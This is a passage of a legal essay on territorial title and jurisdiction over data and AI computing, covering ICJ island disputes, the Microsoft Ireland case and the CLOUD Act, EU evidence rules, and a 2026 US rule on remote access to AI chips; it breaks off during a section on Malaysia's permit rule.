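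The judgment's weak point is that Britain's early acts on the islands, including passing the ordinance of 1917, could not have been those of a sovereign, because Britain did not claim sovereignty over islands so far from the coast until 1930. The ICJ acknowledged this. It said only that it could not ignore these acts, because Britain had maintained that the company running North Borneo was entitled to administer the islands, and the United States had formally accepted this in 1907. The later evidence was thin, but Indonesia had nothing comparable, and neither Indonesia nor the Netherlands had ever protested. The Court found it unusual that Indonesia had not objected even to the lighthouses. Malaysia won by sixteen votes to one, and the only dissenter was the judge Indonesia had appointed for the case.

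Evidence of control still matters in disputes before the Court. *Prinsip Effectivités dalam ICJ Judgment on Land and Maritime Delimitation* (Basri and Furqon, 2025) examines its role in a recent ruling on islands that both Gabon and Equatorial Guinea claimed.

### Silence at Pedra Branca

Malaysia lost Pedra Branca, a granite island, to Singapore in 2008, partly because it had failed to object. The island originally belonged to the Sultanate of Johor, now part of Malaysia. The British built the Horsburgh lighthouse there in 1850 and 1851, and Singapore later took over the lighthouse.

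The ICJ (2008) found the 1844 correspondence inconclusive on whether Johor had given up land for a lighthouse or only allowed the British to build on it. That year the British governor at Singapore, W. J. Butterworth, wrote to Johor's two rulers about the lighthouse, but the parties could not find his letters. One of the rulers, the Temenggong, replied that the East India Company was "at full liberty to put up a Light House" near Point Romania or at any other suitable spot. Butterworth told his superiors that Johor had willingly ceded the site he then had in mind, a different rock, but he never told Johor that he read the reply this way.

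Johor was more careful in 1900, when its Sultan granted the British a lighthouse site on the island of Pulau Pisang. The deed allowed them to use the land only for the lighthouse and let him take it back if they neglected the light. Morocco had taken similar care in a convention of 1865, which preserved its sovereignty over Cape Spartel while a group of foreign powers directed the lighthouse there. Johor had no such document for Pedra Branca, so the ICJ decided the case on what the two sides did afterwards.

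In 1953 a senior Johor official wrote to Singapore that Johor did not claim ownership of Pedra Branca. Malaysia later did not react when Singapore flew its ensign on the island, installed military communications equipment there in 1977 and planned to enlarge it by reclaiming land. According to the ICJ's press release, *Sovereignty over Pedra Branca/Pulau Batu Puteh, Middle Rocks and South Ledge* (2008), the Court gave some weight to this silence. It concluded that sovereignty had passed to Singapore by 1980, when the dispute took shape.

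Kopela notes in *The Legal Value of Silence as State Conduct* that silence amounts to acquiescence only where a state would normally object. A state that has allowed its neighbour to run a lighthouse has no reason to object to the neighbour's routine work there. Dugard (2008), the judge appointed by Malaysia, argues in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard* that most of the evidence showed Singapore behaving much as any lighthouse operator would, and that the letters of 1953 were of uncertain meaning and authority. Judges Simma and Abraham, in their joint dissent from the ICJ (2008) judgment, added that Johor's silence did not imply consent, because Britain and Singapore had never shown clearly and publicly that they meant to act as sovereign.

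The dissenters have a strong case on the flag and a weaker one on the military equipment and the reclamation plans, which have little to do with running a lighthouse. But the equipment and the plans came only a few years before 1980, and without the 1953 letter the majority would have had much less evidence.

### When another state already has title

Pedra Branca is an exception to the general rule that a state with title to a place keeps it, even if another state does most of the governing. The ICJ (1986) stated the rule in a case about the frontier that Burkina Faso and Mali had inherited from French colonial rule. It distinguished four situations. If a state governs territory to which it has title, its acts only confirm the title. If one state has title and another governs, the tribunal should prefer the state with title. If nobody has title, the tribunal must take the acts of government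 into account, as the ICJ later did for Ligitan and Sipadan. If the title is too vague to show exactly what territory it covers, the acts can help to interpret it.

The preference for title has a practical purpose. When Spain's American colonies became independent, large regions were uninhabited or unexplored, and the rule stopped outside powers from claiming them as ungoverned land. African states later accepted their colonial boundaries to preserve stability. If good administration could defeat title, any government could take land from a poorer neighbour by sending teachers and tax collectors across the border.

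Cameroon accused Nigeria of something close to this. As Lake Chad shrank, Nigerians settled on the dry lake bed and on islands on Cameroon's side of the boundary, and Nigerian officials followed them. From the early 1980s a Nigerian local government supported village clinics, paid for classrooms and collected taxes, and in 1981 a Nigerian court decided a case between people from one of the villages. Cameroon was less active. Its officials visited every year from 1982 to 1985 and included 18 villages in the 1984 census, but they had little success once Nigerian troops arrived in 1987.

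If the area had belonged to nobody, Nigeria would have had far better evidence of title than Malaysia had for Sipadan. The ICJ (2002) accepted that providing public health, schooling, policing and justice would normally count as acts of a sovereign. But Britain and France had fixed the boundary by agreement, by 1931 at the latest, and Cameroon had inherited title to the land on its side. The only remaining question was whether Cameroon had acquiesced in losing it. Cameroon had complained about a few incidents and had kept trying to govern. When Nigeria first formally claimed one of the villages, on 14 April 1994, Cameroon protested within a week. The ICJ found no acquiescence. It also rejected Nigeria's argument that long settlement and administration had gradually given it title, and observed that about twenty years would have been far too short in any case.

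The Court reached the same result for the Bakassi peninsula, where Nigeria had provided most of the schools and health centres. Cameroon had few resources to spend there and had seldom protested. But Nigeria had treated Bakassi as Cameroonian until at least 1975, and its diplomats had asked Cameroon's permission before visiting Nigerians living there. Cameroon therefore had little reason to see the schools as a claim to its territory. The Court told Nigeria to withdraw its administration and forces from both areas, according to the ICJ's summary of the judgment, *Land and Maritime Boundary between Cameroon and Nigeria* (2002).

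Other land boundary cases follow a similar order. Sumner compared nine common justifications for territorial claims and found that none always decides a case, but that the ICJ prefers treaties, then inherited colonial boundaries, then effective control. Huber's willingness to let unchallenged government prevail even over an older and complete title is less at odds with this order than it seems, because an owner who never challenges a rival may well have acquiesced. The main change is that the Court has become more reluctant to find acquiescence when the owner has a boundary treaty.

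### The ground under a data centre

In the hypothetical case of the French company that trains a model in Norway, Norway's title to the land is not in doubt. A tribunal that followed these rulings would start from that title, which Norway could lose only by consenting or acquiescing. The tribunal would never consider which of the Canadian operator, the French developer and the American export authorities had the most control over the machines.

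Most of that control would not count anyway. The Canadian firm, like the Indonesian fishermen, acts for its own profit when it rents out computing power. An American export licence is an act of government, and its conditions might closely restrict what the operator does with the chips, but the United States does not issue it with the will to act as sovereign over part of Norway. Indonesia's phrase about personal jurisdiction fits export rules much better than it fitted the turtle ordinance, because export rules apply to a company or a product wherever it goes.

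Norway would not lose any territory by staying silent about such rules, since nobody has claimed any, but its silence might help make a chip's origin an accepted ground for jurisdiction.

The answer would be less simple if two states claimed the same valley and one of them licensed a data centre there. The licence would be good evidence because it is an official act that names the place, unless the state issued it to strengthen its claim after the dispute began. The tribunal would also expect far more government than France provided on Clipperton, because a large data centre needs roads, power, water and police.

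Even undisputed title only partly settles who governs the computing. The ICJ treated rules about turtle eggs as evidence of who owned Sipadan, but owning a place does not make a state the only one that can regulate what people do there. Malaysia's title to Sipadan does not stop Indonesia from making rules for Indonesians who dive there, and Norway's title does not stop France from regulating its own company.

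Distance also mattered more on these islands than in a data centre. A British official had to travel to Sipadan to see whether anyone was taking eggs without a licence. The Canadian operator can stop a training run from an office in Toronto, and the French developer can copy the weights to Paris overnight. Canada or France can order its company to do so without sending an official to Norway, and the rulings on territory do not settle whether such an order is an exercise of power in Norway.

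## Emails stored in Dublin: Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

For more than four years, American prosecutors and Microsoft argued over whether a government uses its power abroad when it orders a company at home to retrieve data from another country. The dispute began on 4 December 2013, when James Francis, a federal magistrate in New York, issued a warrant for the contents of a customer's email account after finding probable cause that someone was using it for drug trafficking. Officials served the warrant at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington.

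Microsoft handed over the account details that it kept in the United States. The messages themselves were in a Dublin data centre run by a Microsoft subsidiary, and the company asked the court to cancel the part of the warrant that covered them. According to the Second Circuit's ruling in *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), the messages were in Ireland because of the country code the user had entered. Microsoft tried to keep each account near its user to reduce delays, but it did not check the country users gave. The courts never learned the customer's nationality or whereabouts. Microsoft staff could retrieve the messages from the United States, where they had access to data on all of the company's servers.

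### Location against control

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 required a warrant for the contents of recent emails. Microsoft argued that Congress meant the word "warrant" to carry its usual limits, and that an American judge can normally authorise searches only on American territory. The government replied that this kind of warrant worked like a subpoena, which obliges a company to produce documents it controls, wherever it keeps them. In *Marc Rich* (1983), for example, the Second Circuit had made a Swiss commodities trader produce business records held abroad.

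Francis agreed with the government. No American agent would enter the Dublin building, and in his view the seizure would take place in the United States, where officials would read the messages. A district judge upheld his decision. The two sides then agreed to a contempt finding against Microsoft so that it could appeal.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for Microsoft in July 2016. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the judges found no sign that Congress had foreign servers in mind when it passed the Act in 1986. They reasoned that the Act mainly protects privacy, so the relevant conduct was the invasion of the customer's privacy, which would happen in Dublin, where Microsoft would seize the messages as the government's agent. They distinguished *Marc Rich* because the Swiss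 trader had to produce its own records, whereas Microsoft was holding someone else's. Microsoft had argued that a court could make a bank hand over transaction records kept at an overseas office but could not make it empty a customer's safe-deposit box there.

The government's position was awkward, because it accepted that location mattered when its own officers copied data and so had to show that an order to a company was different. In 2000, FBI agents in Seattle copied files from computers in Russia, and Russia later charged one of them. While the Microsoft case was under way, the Justice Department proposed a rule for remote searches of computers whose location was unknown, and it conceded that a warrant issued under it would have no effect abroad.

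There is a reasonable argument that a US court can order Microsoft to retrieve emails stored in Dublin without violating the *Lotus* judgment, which forbids a state to exercise its power in another state's territory. Microsoft's American staff could already move files out of Dublin without offending Ireland, and a court order does not obviously turn the same act into American law enforcement on Irish territory. The Second Circuit thought it did, because a company that searches at the government's command acts for the government.

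Ireland filed a brief, avoiding the kind of silence by which Malaysia had lost Pedra Branca. The brief denied that Ireland had to intervene in a foreign court to protect its sovereignty, or that failing to do so would amount to consent. Ireland also offered to consider a request under its treaty with the United States on legal assistance in criminal cases, a route Francis had thought cumbersome.

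The 2016 ruling interpreted an American statute, which Congress could change, and did not hold that international law protected the emails. Other judges were unconvinced. In January 2017 the Second Circuit split four to four on whether to rehear the case, and *Microsoft Corp. v. United States* (2017) records the dissents. A month later a magistrate in Philadelphia ordered Google to hand over emails from foreign servers, although Google's systems moved files between countries automatically.

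The US Supreme Court heard *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018) on 27 February, and some justices asked whether Congress should settle the question instead. Congress did so on 23 March with the *CLOUD Act* (2018), short for Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data. The government then obtained a new warrant for the same emails under the Act. The Court declared the case moot and set aside the appeal ruling without deciding which side had been right.

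### "Possession, custody, or control"

The CLOUD Act requires a provider of email or cloud services to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *Memorandum* (2024), a law firm's advice on how the Act affects European companies, explains that an American court must also have jurisdiction over the company. American courts have jurisdiction over American companies, foreign companies with an American office, and some foreign companies that merely do enough business in the United States.

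In the hypothetical case of the Norwegian data centre, the Canadian operator might therefore have to give American prosecutors a French customer's files if it had an office in New York. The United States would base its jurisdiction on that office, and the American design of the chips would be irrelevant.

The Act does not define "control". In other disputes, some American courts have asked whether a company has a legal right to obtain the documents, and others whether it can obtain them in practice. A parent company can often get files from a wholly owned subsidiary, so storing them with a foreign subsidiary gives little protection. Both tests concern a company's control of data. The United States did not have to control any part of Dublin to obtain the emails, and obtaining them gave it no authority over the city.

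The US Department of Justice maintains that the Act merely restored the law as it stood before 2016. The Department also argues that the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to have the same power over data that providers in their territory control, "no matter where stored". That last phrase is the Department's reading of the convention, which refers to data in a person's possession or control and does not expressly mention data in other countries. Still, the reading makes it harder for other members to object to the American rule in principle.

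#### When foreign law forbids disclosure

The CLOUD Act gives a provider 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change an American order to disclose a customer's data if the provider reasonably believes that the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The court may grant the request under the Act only if it finds that disclosure would in fact break that law, that the provider is right about the customer, and that the interests of justice favour cancelling or changing the order.

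A government qualifies only if it has made an agreement with the United States under the Act. Ireland had no such agreement in 2018, so Microsoft could not have used this procedure for the emails in Dublin. It would have had to rely on comity, the older judicial practice of weighing another state's interests. An article published by Conventus Law lists factors such as the nationality and location of the data's owner, the host state's security interests, and whether officials could have used a legal assistance treaty. Under comity, an American judge makes the decision and Ireland cannot veto it.

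The agreements also help foreign police. *Against Data Exceptionalism* (Woods, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of London detectives who need evidence about bank robberies from a suspect's account with Dropbox, a Californian storage company. Britain has authority to punish robbery in London, but American law generally stopped the company from giving the contents of an account directly to foreign police. *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) explains that an agreement lifts this restriction in cases of serious crime, and that the US government does not review each request. The foreign police may not target Americans, and the US government must first find that the other country's law adequately protects privacy and civil liberties.

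Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. The US Department of Justice's white paper *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* describes the arrangement as mutual, with each country removing legal barriers to the other's orders. A state that signs gives up some of its power to object and gains faster access to data held by American companies. The exchange is probably worthwhile for most governments, because so many of their citizens use American services.

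### Whether data has a location

The law professor Jennifer Daskal argued in 2015 that data fits badly with rules based on territory. As Woods summarises her view, data moves between countries almost instantly, a provider can split a file among several countries, and users may be far from their data. The Dublin emails illustrate the problem, because a drug dealer in New York could have put his messages beyond the reach of an American warrant by claiming to live in Ireland when he opened the account.

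Eichensehr notes in *Data Extraterritoriality* that data always has a physical location, but it can be anywhere, and parts of the data can be in many places at once. This is a problem for the traditional rules, which assume that a state can find out where a thing is before deciding who has authority over it.

Woods replies that courts have dealt with similar things for centuries. A customer who deposits two five-dollar notes in a bank does not expect the same notes back, and neither the customer nor a court needs to know which vault they are in. Debts and company shares also cross borders, and courts have rules for locating them or manage without a location. If anything, Woods finds data easier to locate than a debt, because it sits on drives that are bolted to the floor in some country and that police can seize. Computer scientists who filed a brief in the Microsoft case thought it impractical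 to scatter one person's emails across distant data centres.

Companies behave as if location matters. Google served users in mainland China from Hong Kong but kept its customers' data in Taiwan and Singapore, where the Chinese authorities could not seize it.

Woods treats the data's location as one of several grounds a state might rely on. Others are where the crime did its harm and the nationality of the suspect, the victim or the company holding the data. He therefore rejects both Microsoft's position that only the server's location counts and Google's that only the company's home does. He is closer to Daskal than his title suggests, since both think a server's location is a poor test on its own.

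*Data Institutionalism*, a reply by Clopton, welcomes Woods's comparisons with older legal puzzles, but *Against 'Against Data Exceptionalism'* (2016) accuses Woods of conflating different questions of jurisdiction. The accusation has some force, because Woods treats the accepted grounds for making rules as possible grounds for accessing data, although he recognises that obtaining evidence is a matter of enforcement. For example, Britain's right to punish a robbery in London does not by itself entitle its police to copy files in California.

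The comparison with money is also weak because data is far easier to copy than money or debts, a point Woods mentions but plays down. A debt no longer exists once the borrower repays it, but a file that police copy from Dublin is still in Dublin. This hardly matters for an email, because the investigators only want to read it.

### The European answer

European law makes it harder for companies to obey such American orders. Under the EU's data protection regulation, an order from a foreign court does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. A Seattle company with European customers may therefore be unable to obey both American and European law.

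The EU has nevertheless adopted much the same approach for its own investigators. Its e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, allows judges and prosecutors in one member state to order a provider in another to produce electronic evidence, wherever the data is. The provider normally has ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The rules cover companies that offer services in the Union, even foreign ones, so the EU is acting partly as a market state. Foreign companies must name an establishment or a representative in the Union to receive the orders.

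When laws conflict, the Regulation gives providers more room to challenge an order than the CLOUD Act does. A provider can argue that complying would break the law of any country outside the EU, even one that has no agreement with the EU. A court in the state that issued the order then weighs the interests involved, and may still uphold the order.

None of this stops an American order from reaching data in Europe. On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that, without French consent, Microsoft would never give the US government data that French public bodies had entrusted to it. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. His answer surprised many people in France, although it followed directly from the wording of the 2018 Act.

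Some European customers have responded by changing who runs the service. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* argues that companies outside the United States can shelter data from the exclusive reach of American law by changing how they manage their cloud services. Microsoft tried a version of this in Germany from 2016, with a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary as trustee. Microsoft supplied the technology but could not open customers' files without the trustee's permission, so it had a good argument that it did not control them. Microsoft stopped taking new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021.

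France already certifies cloud services under a national scheme, SecNumCloud, which limits foreign ownership and requires protection against foreign law. A proposed EU law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would grade services on four levels. Jake Madders, who runs a hosting company, explains in Computer Weekly's *Why legal control beats location in data sovereignty* that the lowest level would require little more than keeping the data in Europe, while the highest would require independence from interference by other countries. Madders writes as if the proposal were already law, and his company competes with the large American clouds. But he is right that an American court can still reach a data centre in London if its parent company is in Virginia.

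### From emails to weights and training clusters

Weights resemble the Dublin emails in the ways that mattered to the court. A company can retrieve them from another country without sending anyone there, and the server's location may reveal little about who is using them. If an American cloud company stored the French developer's weights in Singapore, a prosecutor with a valid warrant could probably demand a copy. If the developer kept the weights on its own servers, the government might not need the CLOUD Act, since *Marc Rich* allows a subpoena for a company's own records abroad if an American court has jurisdiction over it.

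A copy of the data is much less useful to a regulator than to a detective. A detective only needs to read the emails, but a government worried about a dangerous model wants to know that nobody else can run it. The CLOUD Act deals with disclosure to investigators. It gives American officials no power to make a provider delete the original or stop a training run, and it does not create a licensing system for AI. A home state that wanted to control the weights would need a separate law.

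A training cluster, the linked chips on which a developer trains a model, fits Woods's description of hardware bolted to the floor better than an email account does. The operator spent months or years choosing the site and securing electricity for it, whereas an email account's location can depend on a country code. Everyone involved knows where the cluster is, so the objection that users cannot know which country they are dealing with mostly doesn't apply.

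Corporate control is still powerful in such a place, but mainly for stopping work. The Canadian operator could halt the French developer's run from Toronto, but it could not keep the run going if Norway cut off the power. It also could not move the building, the grid connection and the technicians to Canada the way Microsoft could move emails to Redmond. If the Norwegian police sealed the hall, the staff inside would have to obey them, even if head office had ordered otherwise.

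Existing files are the exception, because the operator may be able to copy them out before the police arrive. Norway could forbid the transfer and punish the operator's local subsidiary afterwards, but that would not recover the files if the operator had also wiped the servers. To keep control of model weights, a host state needs some authority over remote access as well as over the building.

Ireland would easily have passed the Palmas test for Dublin, and the United States never claimed otherwise. But passing it would not have settled whether Microsoft had to produce the emails, because the dispute was about an order to a company rather than sovereignty over territory.

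## The 2026 United States rule on renting chips in foreign data centres

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell Nvidia's most powerful AI chips to Chinese companies, and it has seldom granted one for the newest chips. But until November 2026 those companies could usually rent the same chips in other countries. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres, including sites in Malaysia and Singapore. A company from outside China owned the chips, and the Chinese customer sent its data over the internet and received the finished weights.

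INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, did much the same in Indonesia. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation published the same month, Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a server maker in California, which sold 32 racks of servers to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Each rack held 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 2,300 in all. Indosat put them in a data centre in Jakarta, with INF Tech as the customer, and the chips never went to China.

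Renting chips in foreign data centres was generally lawful because American export controls applied to goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents computing power receives only the results of a calculation. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took this position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014. In May 2025 the Bureau warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train models for weapons or military intelligence, but ordinary commercial work was still allowed.

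In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. Exporters therefore needed a licence to sell chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one. Quartz (2026) reported that some Chinese companies may have bought Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries without a licence.

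Renting chips could also differ little from owning them. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. If an intermediary runs a hall full of chips for one customer, that customer has most of the benefits of owning them.

Members of Congress wanted to control remote access directly. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an article by the data centre contractor Introl, reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would extend export control law to the remote use of chips from abroad. The Commerce Department's rule, in force since 19 November 2026, has a similar effect but regulates the chip itself.

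### What the rule requires

The rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It refers to "Super Intelligence", or SI, because an executive order of September 2026 directed officials to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The change of name does not limit the rule to unusually capable models. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export rule.

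#### Data centres with Chinese customers

The main clause applies to data centres in every country. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide applications case by case.

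The clause exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or a social media user sees next. ByteDance could therefore rent a large cluster to rank TikTok videos, but the data centre's operator would need a licence if ByteDance used the same cluster to train a language model. The same chips can do both, so the operator has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

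#### Twelve million units

A volume becomes significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies the trillions of operations it can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing 12 million by 15,824 gives 758, so about 760 H100s are enough to reach the threshold. With newer chips it takes fewer:

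| Nvidia chip | TPP of each chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,824 | about 760 |
| Blackwell, as sold in the GB200 racks (2024) | about 40,000 | about 300 |

INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips come to about 92 million units, nearly eight times the threshold. Five of Indosat's 32 racks would have been enough to cross it.

The limit is low for a rule about advanced models. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, about twenty times as many as the limit allows. A smaller cluster can do the same calculation if it runs for longer, which is some reason to set the limit below the size of a frontier cluster. But a limit this low also covers companies that are far from the frontier, and it will cover more of them as chips improve, unless the Bureau raises it.

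Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among connected data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that the Bureau adds together data centres that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. A customer who rents from several unconnected operators seems better able to avoid the threshold, at least if it can divide its work among them.

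#### Changes after the sale

The rule continues to apply after a chip has reached its buyer. Suppose the Canadian operator of the hypothetical Norwegian data centre replaces its French customer with Alibaba and gives it more than 12 million units of computing power. The operator would need a licence from Washington to serve this Chinese customer, even though the chips do not move, because American export law treats a change in an item's use or user within one country as a transfer. Morrison Foerster point out that this is so even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale.

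Data centres that already had large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is unusual, because breaking an export rule normally exposes a company to fines or prosecution. The consequence may differ here because an operator that only continues an old contract has not exported, re-exported or transferred anything since the rule began. Morrison Foerster consider some of the Bureau's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable".

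#### Five countries and an American exemption

A separate clause requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The Bureau chose these countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. It can add other countries to the list.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the exemption depends on monthly reports. A data centre in Johor with a Malaysian parent would thus have to apply for a licence to order the same chips that an American-owned neighbour could order without one. The exemption covers only the five-country clause, so an American cloud company still needs a licence if it rents enough chips to Alibaba. Applying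 these rules requires deciding which country a company belongs to, which can be difficult.

The last threat is to governments. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them, require more licences or lower their standing in the export control system. It may also put companies and individuals involved on its blacklist, the Entity List. The summary of the rule does not define "tolerate", so a government cannot easily tell how much enforcement would satisfy Washington.

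#### The rule it replaced

The November rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for close allies and smaller orders. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

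The AI Diffusion Rule had also put the weights of the largest closed models under export control, including some that companies trained abroad on American chips. The 2026 rule removes that category. The United States therefore still claims control over American chips abroad, but no longer over such weights trained on them. If a Chinese company lawfully trains a model in Johor, the 2026 rule gives Washington no separate power to stop it copying the weights to Shanghai.

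### The claim that authority follows technology

Under American regulations, some goods are permanently subject to American export law. These include goods of American origin wherever they are, foreign goods with more than a set share of American content, and some foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. The rule covering this last category, known as the foreign direct product rule, is essential for controlling AI chips because Nvidia designs its chips in California but a Taiwanese company makes most of them in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) notes that the restriction on Brazil applies even to American-designed chips made elsewhere.

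The new control on data centres has no minimum share of American content. Morrison Foerster describe it as a "see-through" provision, under which an American chip remains subject to the rule after a foreign company has built it into a foreign machine. The doubt about whether one American component gives the United States a genuine connection with a foreign machine is therefore now a practical one, although the chip accounts for most of the price of an AI server.

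The best defence of the claim is that the United States may set conditions on the sale, since it has no general duty to let Nvidia sell to anyone. An Indonesian company that freely chooses to buy American chips, knowing that it may not rent them to certain customers, has accepted a limit on what it is buying, much as a tenant accepts a lease that forbids subletting.

National security is a second link between the United States and chip rentals abroad. A state may make rules about foreign conduct that threatens its fundamental interests, and the Bureau of Industry and Security argues that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage. Renting a large cluster to a Chinese military laboratory seems as clear a modern example of such conduct as any.

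The United States also has a good answer to the *Lotus* prohibition on exercising power in another state's territory. It can punish Indosat without sending anyone to Jakarta, because officials in the United States can refuse the next licence, blacklist the company or fine an American supplier.

The main objection is that goods have no nationality. Ships have one, as the *Lotus* did, because states register them and other states recognise the registration. States don't register chips in this way. Once Indosat owns a chip and has installed it in Jakarta, the chip is Indonesian property in Indonesia, and the usual grounds for jurisdiction point to Indonesia.

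This objection is sound, but it defeats only the argument from origin. The United States can still rely on the conditions of sale or on security. These grounds support control over the first sale fairly well, but they are much weaker when a later owner, who never agreed to anything, changes customers under a rule that did not exist when Nvidia sold the chips. The rule's breadth also weakens the security argument, because the rule covers a Chinese company training a model to detect tumours as well as one working for the army. A licensing officer can allow the tumour model, but the company still has to ask a foreign government for permission.

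### The Siberian pipeline dispute

The United States made a similar claim in 1982, when Western European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to independent foreign companies that made equipment under American licences, such as European manufacturers that built turbines to a General Electric design.

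The European Community protested that August. In its legal comments, it argued that "goods and technology do not have any nationality" and that no known rule of international law allowed a state to use goods abroad as a basis for jurisdiction over the people who controlled them. It also objected that the ban disrupted companies' existing contracts.

Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies from obeying the American ban, and France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors. The United States responded by cutting Dresser France off from American goods and technology. In September a Dutch court ordered another American-owned company, Sensor Nederland, to deliver equipment it had sold for use in the Soviet Union, after finding that none of the accepted grounds of jurisdiction justified the ban. Reagan lifted the restrictions in November,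 after talks with the allies about trade with the Soviet bloc.

As a precedent, the dispute favours the objectors, because the states whose companies were affected rejected the American claim and the United States withdrew the measure. It is not conclusive, because Reagan did not concede the legal point, no international court ruled on it, and the United States has continued to control re-exports ever since. The security argument for the 1982 ban was also weaker than the one for the chip rule, which concerns what the chips can do. The ban's immediate purpose was to punish the Soviet Union over Poland.

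European factories could finish the turbines if their governments protected them, because they already had the designs and some of the American parts. An operator in Johor can keep using its present chips, but it will need new ones within a few years. Most customers still want Nvidia's, and a Malaysian order to ignore Washington would not supply them.

Other governments have begun to make similar claims. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to trade in certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. It suspended the measure a month later during a truce with the United States. The measure makes it harder for China to argue that the origin of goods can never justify a state's control over them abroad, although one suspended measure does not create a rule of customary law.

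### How other governments responded

China objected the day after the Commerce Department released the rule. Its foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests", as quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

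The governments of the countries that host the chips were much milder, and Malaysia had obvious reasons for caution. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply with the American rules. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that he planned to inform all 117 approved projects once he knew what the rules required of them. He also wanted Washington to explain how the rules applied to services for third parties.

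Johari was less accommodating about past conduct, saying that Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centres had illegally re-exported chips and that he wanted to see shipping documents before accusing anyone. Alhadjri and Zain (2026) report in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that a deputy minister nevertheless promised to review chip shipments with help from customs.

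Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer position on 1 December. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he accepted an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies may go only to the United States, but refused any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. His remarks were about manufacturing, whereas the November rule is mainly about chips that arrive in Malaysia and who uses them there. Still, he was willing to let Washington direct American companies in Malaysia but not anyone else, which is close to the ordinary principle that a state may regulate its own nationals abroad.

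#### Malaysia's own permit rule

Malaysia had already started to control the chips under its own law. Since 14 July 2025 its trade ministry has required a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or move them through the country. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days beforehand if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse the goods.

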